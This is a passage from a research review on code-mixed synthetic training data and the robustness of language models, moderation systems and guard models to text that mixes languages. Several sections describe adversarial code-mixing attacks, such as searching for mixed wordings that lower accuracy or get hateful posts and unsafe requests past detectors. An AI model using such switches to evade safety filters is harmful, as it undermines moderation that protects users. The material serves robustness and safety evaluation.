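Training on synthetic examples alone, with no natural tweets, gave a score of 0.3144, about what random guessing would achieve with three classes. Li and Murray count this as a success because mBERT scored only 0.1696 before any training on the task, but it is discouraging for developers who want to use a method like CAT because they have no natural training data. The source of the neutral examples may partly explain the low score. The positive and negative examples started as English tweets, but the neutral ones came from the same general collection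 of translations that Santy and colleagues used for Hindi. A model could learn to recognise neutral examples by their formal style, which wouldn't help with neutral tweets.

### Does it matter where the switches fall?

In CAT, the switches can fall almost anywhere. Real speakers prefer to switch in certain places, and a program can learn some of these preferences from natural text. In *The Impact of Code-switched Synthetic Data Quality is Task Dependent*, Hamed, Vu and Habash (2025) studied whether following these preferences makes the training data more useful. They worked on conversations in Egyptian Arabic mixed with English, and tested on about 900 code-mixed sentences that people had spoken.

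They started with 309,000 Arabic sentences that had English translations, and made mixed versions in several ways:

- The dictionary method replaces random Arabic words with English words from a dictionary.
- Random alignment replaces random Arabic words with the matching words of the English translation. This is the closest to CAT, although it replaces 19% of the words, a share taken from real speech, while CAT replaces about half of the phrases in each mixed sentence.
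- Predicted alignment does the same, but a model chooses which words to replace. The model learned from natural sentences which words speakers tend to say in English.
- Two further methods follow the equivalence constraint and the matrix-language frame.
- Back-translation uses a translation model that turns English sentences into mixed ones. Its training data also included natural mixed sentences.

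The table shows results on the code-mixed test sentences for systems that also trained on about 3,300 natural sentences. The word error rate measures mistakes in the transcript, so lower is better. The chrF++ score measures how much an English translation overlaps with a correct one, so higher is better. The ranges cover two ways of choosing among the sentences that a theory allows.

| Synthetic data | Speech recognition (word error rate, %) | Speech translation (chrF++) |
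|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 41.6 |
| Dictionary | 33.1 | 41.2 |
| Random alignment | 32.5 | 42.0 |
| Equivalence constraint | 32.6–32.9 | 41.7–42.2 |
| Matrix-language frame | 33.0–33.1 | 41.8 |
| Predicted alignment | 32.5 | 43.0 |
| Back-translation | 32.4 | 43.3 |

Random switches worked as well as learned ones for speech recognition, but learned switches worked better for translation, including when the input was written text. There, back-translation raised the chrF++ score by 1.3 points and predicted alignment raised it by 0.7, while random alignment and the two theories did not improve it significantly. The dictionary method made the translations worse, which Hamed and colleagues attribute to wrong word choices that change the meaning.

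The two tasks use the synthetic text differently. In speech recognition, it only trains a language model that helps choose between possible transcripts. That model mostly needs to cover the words that may occur, and the error rate was indeed closely related to the share of test words missing from the training text. A translation system, by contrast, has to learn what the mixed sentence means.

Three annotators had also rated how natural 150 of the synthetic sentences sounded. The methods that produced more natural sentences led to better translations, with a correlation of 0.97 when the systems had natural training data and 0.92 when they didn't. For speech recognition with natural training data, more natural sentences also went with a lower error rate, but the correlation of −0.56 wasn't statistically significant. Hamed and colleagues conclude that the relation doesn't hold for speech recognition,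 but with only eight methods to compare, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

The correlations for translation aren't conclusive either. Back-translation and predicted alignment both learned from the corpus that supplied the test sentences, so they may have picked up its subjects and vocabulary as well as its patterns of switching. The correlation was still 0.92 in the test without natural data, which included neither method. But all the methods in that test except the dictionary performed about equally well, so the dictionary's poor result probably accounts for most of the correlation.

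Li and Murray have some evidence on the same question from sentiment analysis. Translating random phrases into Hindi gave a score of 0.5860, compared with 0.5719 for random single words. They take this as a sign that people switch languages by the phrase. But with the meaningless marker, phrases scored slightly lower than single words, 0.5664 against 0.5686. If the position of the switches mattered, phrases should have done better there too, so the advantage of Hindi phrases may have come from better translations.

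Hamed and colleagues' results also show how much natural data can help. A speech recogniser trained on Arabic and English separately had a word error rate of 64.5% on the mixed sentences. The best synthetic text reduced this to 61.7%, while the 3,300 natural sentences reduced it to 34.4%. Only the natural sentences came with recordings, so this isn't a fair comparison of natural and synthetic mixing. But a team that can record and transcribe a few thousand real sentences should probably do that first.

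### Spelling, script and domain

Li and Murray also tested their synthetic data with stronger models, which gives a rough idea of how much familiarity with social media matters. XLM-R scored 0.6034 on the Hindi-English tweets when trained on natural examples alone. XLM-T, a version of XLM-R with further pre-training on millions of tweets in over thirty languages, scored 0.6491. Adding the synthetic examples with the marker raised XLM-R's score by 0.053 but XLM-T's by only 0.011. The further pre-training seems to have already given XLM-T most of the benefit of the synthetic examples. Some of the tweets in that pre-training were probably code-mixed, so familiarity with informal style may not be the only reason.

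Models can also improve on natural mixed text without training on any additional mixing. Liu and colleagues, for example, modestly improved XLM-R's results on tweets from the same Hindi-English competition by making small changes to embeddings. A similar gain from CAT on such tweets wouldn't by itself show that the model had become better at handling switches between languages.

Much of the Hindi in the texts used for GLUECoS was originally in Latin letters, but Khanuja and colleagues used a program to convert it to Devanagari where they could. The conversion removes much of the spelling variation that makes real messages difficult for mBERT, so a gain on GLUECoS may be larger or smaller than the gain on messages as people type them.

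*Synthetic Data Generation and Joint Learning for Robust Code-Mixed Translation* (2024) trains a translation system on 4.2 million synthetic Hindi-English sentences in Latin letters, and on a copy in which a program misspelled 60% of the words. The program makes typical typing errors, such as "trasnfer" for "transfer", without checking whether they fool the system. For the test, two bilingual annotators read Hindi sentences and wrote down the first mixed version that came to mind, within five seconds and with whatever spelling they liked. These 2,507 sentences are more natural than a program's output, but they are translations that two people wrote on request. The paper reports that its system translates mixed or noisy text better than earlier methods.

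Training on real text also has drawbacks. Mazumder and colleagues found that continuing to pre-train mBERT and XLM-R on real Hindi-English text made them better at matching a mixed sentence to its English counterpart. However, it made them worse at matching English sentences to Hindi ones in Devanagari, which the original models had done well. Further training with Hindi only in Latin letters reduced mBERT's success at matching Hindi and mixed sentences by 23%, whereas a version that also kept Hindi in Devanagari improved by 37%. This suggests that CAT might work better for Hindi speakers if its training sentences used both scripts.

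Mazumder and colleagues then trained the encoders to give similar embeddings to three versions of the same sentence, one in English, one in Hindi and one mixed. They report that this improved sentiment analysis and hate speech detection on code-mixed text. Tan and Joty hoped CAT would change a model's representations in much the same way, but Mazumder and colleagues achieved this with mixed sentences from existing collections of Hindi-English text instead of random substitutions.

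## Do the findings hold for large language models and moderation systems?

Large language models still answer fewer questions correctly when foreign words replace some of the English ones, but the reported losses are much smaller than those Bumblebee caused in 2021. Much of the difference is probably because Bumblebee searched for the most damaging version of each sentence, whereas the studies of 2025 and 2026 use mixed sentences generated without testing their effect on the model. The closest comparison is therefore Tan and Joty's random mixing, which also did much less damage than their search.

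### Foreign words in English, and English words in other languages

*Lost in the Mix* tests eight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and ALLaM families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It combines XNLI with Belebele, a reading comprehension test, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replaced English nouns with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones where the grammar allowed. Every model lost accuracy with every language. The average loss was 5.6 percentage points, and the largest was 11 points, for Llama 8B with Arabic. The two largest models lost only 3 or 4 points.

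By contrast, putting English nouns into text in the other four languages raised accuracy in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it by a point in one. The table gives the percent accuracy for a few combinations.

| Model and other language | English only | English with foreign nouns | Other language with English nouns | Other language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
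| Mistral 7B, Arabic | 57 | 47 | 48 | 35 |
| Llama 8B, Arabic | 59 | 48 | 44 | 38 |
| Llama 70B, Arabic | 70 | 66 | 66 | 61 |
| Llama 70B, German | 70 | 66 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 72B, French | 69 | 65 | 68 | 68 |

In the Arabic rows, accuracy on mixed text lies between accuracy on English and accuracy on Arabic, so much of the loss could come from the models' weaker Arabic. A weaker second language can't explain the last row, where Qwen 72B did worse on English with French nouns than on either language alone. Mixing itself seems to have lowered its score by about 3 points. Birshert and Artemova's flight-booking models had the same problem, but much more severely.

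In a second version of the test, a program replaced about 20% of the words at random, ignoring grammar. If the models depend on grammatical switches, this version should have been harder, but scores fell slightly less on average, by 5.0 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grammar, because nouns carry much of a question's meaning and the two versions probably changed different numbers of words.

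Using more languages at once didn't consistently lower accuracy either. On MMLU, Llama 70B scored 77% in English, 72% with nouns in Arabic and Chinese, 70% with French and German, and 70% with all four. Unlike Bumblebee, this test has no search that could take advantage of the extra candidates.

### Harder questions and more languages

In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 difficult factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote four code-mixed versions of each question for each of twelve languages, from Spanish to Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra. It also wrote versions in Latin letters for Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu.

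Winata and colleagues report an average loss of about 11% relative to scores on the English questions. GPT-4.1's F1 score fell from 40.1 to 36.8, that of Llama 3.3 70B from 19.5 to 17.2, and that of GPT-OSS 120B from 28.3 to 22.2. Olmo 3 32B's score hardly changed, going from 7.60 to 7.57, but this is little evidence of robustness because the model could answer few of the questions even in English.

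The comparison is only with English, so it doesn't show how a model would do on questions entirely in Hindi or Korean. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares questions in a Hindi-English mix with questions entirely in Hindi. In every model tested, the share of answers without invented content was about the same for both, and the large gap was between Hindi and English. The mixed questions kept Hindi grammar and switched only content words, so they may have been easier than real messages.

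Writing the factual questions in Latin letters had no consistent effect on scores. GPT-4.1 scored 37.4 on Hindi-English questions in either script. With Latin letters, GPT-OSS 20B's score fell from 19.2 to 11.7 on Marathi-English questions, while Gemma 3 12B's rose from 7.4 to 9.7 on Bengali-English ones. Some newer models may have overcome the weakness with Latin letters that Tan and Joty found in XLM-R, although a language model probably spells more regularly than people typing on their phones.

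Winata and colleagues also asked native speakers to rate how natural the mixed questions sounded, from 1 to 5. Questions with the grammar of the other language averaged 3.88, and those with English grammar averaged 2.99. Seven of the eleven models still did better on the questions with English grammar, though the average difference was only half a point. Without the search, the English-based mixing in Tan and Joty's attacks may therefore be slightly easier for large language models than the kind people use.

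Neither the noun test nor the factual questions show how far an attack could lower accuracy. Researchers could find out by running Bumblebee on an open model such as Llama 3.1. The tests also leave out the strongest models of 2026, which may lose less accuracy.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

*Lost in the Mix* compares two ways to reduce the losses. The first is to tell the model, in an added instruction, that the text mixes English with another language. This raised Qwen 72B's accuracy with Chinese nouns from 65% to 72%, above its 69% in plain English. But it lowered Llama 70B's accuracy with the same nouns from 67% to 50%.

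These changes may have little to do with code-mixing. The instruction itself could have helped Qwen in general or disrupted how Llama gives its answers, and the plain English questions did not include it. Adding a similar instruction to the English questions would have tested both explanations.

Fine-tuning had steadier results. Llama 8B had lost between 7 and 11 points, depending on the language, and training it to write mixed sentences recovered 3 or 4 points in each of the four languages. However, it was the only model fine-tuned, whereas all eight received the instruction, so the evidence doesn't show that fine-tuning works reliably across models. The training examples also contained whole translations, which could account for part of the gain.

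### A moderation system for Tamil and English

A moderation system can label a post as hateful or harmless, or pass a difficult case to a person. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) tests how such a system treats the same post in English and in a mixture of Tamil and English. The main detector is mBERT, fine-tuned on English posts, so the study extends the evidence to moderation but not to large language models.

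The detector gives each post *x* a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1 for the risk that it is hateful. The system then chooses an action:

$$\text{action}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{allow} & \text{if } s(x)<0.031\\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s(x)>0.80\\ \text{human review} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues chose the two thresholds on 738 English posts. They wanted to send as few posts as possible to human reviewers while allowing at most 5% of the hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. They used the same thresholds on 3,017 test posts, each in English, Tamil-English and Tamil. The table gives percentages.

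| Result | English | Tamil-English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts sent to human review | 13.8 | 29.7 | 63.7 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9 | 10.4 | 6.0 |
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Posts with a different action than in English | – | 26.5 | 55.7 |

Code-mixing changed the moderation system's action on about 800 of the 3,017 posts. It more than doubled the work for human reviewers. The system flagged 50% more harmless posts but allowed only about a quarter as many hateful ones.

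Of the hateful posts that the system had allowed in English, it sent 79% to review in the mixed version, flagged 12% and allowed 9%. This complicates the fear that mixing mainly helps hateful posts get past filters. The low threshold for allowing a post probably explains the result. The system allows a post only if the detector gives it a very low probability of being harmful, and unfamiliar words raise that probability.

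The detector didn't get better at recognising hate, though. The published rates at which posts moved between actions imply that the share of hateful posts flagged automatically fell from about 85% to about 80%. A system with a single threshold and no human review might let some of those posts through. Even with review, the outcome depends on whether the reviewers can read Tamil-English posts.

Harmless posts were affected more. By the same calculation, the share allowed immediately fell from about 77% to about 50%, while the share sent to review rose from about 16% to about 40%. Most of the new false flags were on posts that the system had been uncertain about in English. It flagged 28% of those after mixing, but only 1.5% of the harmless posts that it had allowed in English. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues point out that the extra delay and scrutiny would fall on communities that often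 mix languages.

One of their examples suggests how mixing can cause a false flag. The system sent the English sentence "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim" to review, but flagged the code-mixed version, "Muslim aga iruppathil entha problem-um illa", which means roughly that there is no problem in being a Muslim. A detector trained on English will recognise "Muslim" and "problem", but may miss *illa*, which supplies the negation. That would also explain why false flags didn't rise for posts entirely in Tamil, which have fewer English words to mislead the detector.

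The size of the effect depends on the detector. With MetaHateBERT, a hate-speech model that Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues used without fine-tuning, the share of harmless posts flagged rose from 2.9% to 43.6%. With HateBERT, the system sent every post to review in both versions, so no action changed.

They also tried sending a post to review whenever its English and mixed versions led to different actions. This reduced false flags on the mixed posts to 4.6% and missed hate to 0.3%, but the share sent to review rose to 35.5%. A real platform would receive only the mixed post, so it would first have to translate it, and translation errors could reduce the benefit.

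### What the generated pairs leave out

Starting from the same posts makes the comparison between languages fairer, but people wrote neither version. The English originals come from HateBenchSet, a collection of texts that language models generated and people labelled. A program made the Tamil-English versions. The results may therefore differ for real posts, with their slang, irregular spelling and references to earlier conversations.

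Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues removed about 1,000 generated pairs, a quarter of the total, because of problems such as changed meanings or wrong labels. They describe a manual check of 500 random pairs, too few to account for all the removals, and they acknowledge that errors may remain. If the program made a harmless post hateful, correctly flagging it would count as a false positive. Filtering may also have removed the posts that were hardest to translate, which could make the test easier than real use.

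More importantly, the program didn't search for versions of hateful posts that would get past the detector. An attacker can try several wordings and keep the one that works. The fall in missed hate is an average over one version of each post, so it is weak evidence about the worst case. Even if the system sends most mixed versions to review, an attacker could still find some that it allows.

### Should safety training include mixed text?

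*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that mixed-language requests can draw unsafe answers from language models more effectively than requests in one language. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding code-mixed adversarial examples to safety training. It cites evidence of the problem, but no experiment in which such training solved it.

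Some safety data leaves out the way multilingual people write. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a 46-language guard model, a classifier that screens for harmful content. The instructions for translating its training data require Devanagari for Hindi, "never Romanized Hinglish". Developers have good reason to add the missing kinds of writing, but that doesn't mean the new examples should be adversarial, or that training on one language mixture will help with others.

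Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, trained a guard model on Bangla requests in three forms: Bangla script, Latin letters, and Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. They first tested six large language models, including Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, on classifying requests into four levels of harm. The average macro-F1 was 38.4 in Bangla script, 36.1 on mixed requests and 30.7 in Latin letters. The models labelled 47.0% of unsafe requests as safe in Bangla script, 49.1% when mixed and 63.4% in Latin letters. Mixing therefore made them miss slightly more unsafe requests than Bangla script did, and unlike the Tamil system, they couldn't refer difficult cases to a person.

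The trained guard model did far better, with a macro-F1 of 87.8 in Bangla script, 88.3 on mixed requests and 84.4 in Latin letters. But the same program mixed the same languages for the training and test requests, so the score doesn't show whether the benefit extends to other mixtures. Of the test's 698 safe requests, 576 also started as product reviews, which Kabir and colleagues turned into customer-service requests with fixed templates. A model trained on similar examples could learn to recognise the templates instead of judging whether a request is safe.

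A guard model may not need code-mixed training examples. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) fine-tuned XLM-R on a safety dataset in English and whole translations of it into twelve other languages. On mixed-language harmful requests, the base version had an F1 score of 93.2 and the large version 92.5, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3, a much larger model. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in single languages, the two versions scored 93.4 and 93.3, so mixing made little difference. Whole translations also accounted for much of CAT's gain on XNLI.

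However, the scores may overstate how well CREST works, because a model that flags every request would get a perfect score on a set that contains only harmful ones. On XSTest, which checks whether models wrongly treat harmless requests as dangerous, the two versions of CREST scored only 67.0 and 69.8. Bansal and Mishra, who work for Repello AI, don't report how often CREST flags harmless code-mixed requests.

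*Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of mixing. It compares two versions of Qwen 2 with 1.5 billion parameters. One was trained further on separate Korean and English text. The other was trained first on text that mixed words from both languages, then on text that mixed sentences from both, and finally on separate text in each language. The second version resisted harmful requests better in Korean and in Korean-English mixtures. It also refused more often in English, but English attacks succeeded no less often.

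Since both versions were trained on Korean and English, extra exposure to them is less likely to explain the difference. The training used general text instead of safety examples, so the model may have become better at applying to Korean what it had already learned about harmful requests in English. This result is encouraging for mixed training, but the test used the same two languages, and the training didn't select switches that had caused the model to make errors.

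Researchers could test the recommendation better by training three versions of one model on the same safety data, adding whole translations to the first, random mixtures to the second and adversarial mixtures to the third. They could leave some languages out of training, then use those languages to generate new adversarial examples against each version. A fixed set of adversarial examples would be easier to reuse, but it could exaggerate the gains, as it did for CAT.

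Such a test should also include plenty of harmless mixed-language text. If most of the mixed examples in training are harmful, a model can learn to treat mixing as a warning sign. It would then miss fewer attacks but wrongly flag more harmless text from people who mix languages every day. Dan and colleagues similarly warn that efforts to remove toxic language may suppress legitimate dialects.

The model's ability in each separate language also needs checking. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026) surveyed 1,451 papers on code-mixing and found that few test how training on mixed data affects this ability. In IndoRobusta, classifiers trained only on mixed data did poorly on ordinary Indonesian.
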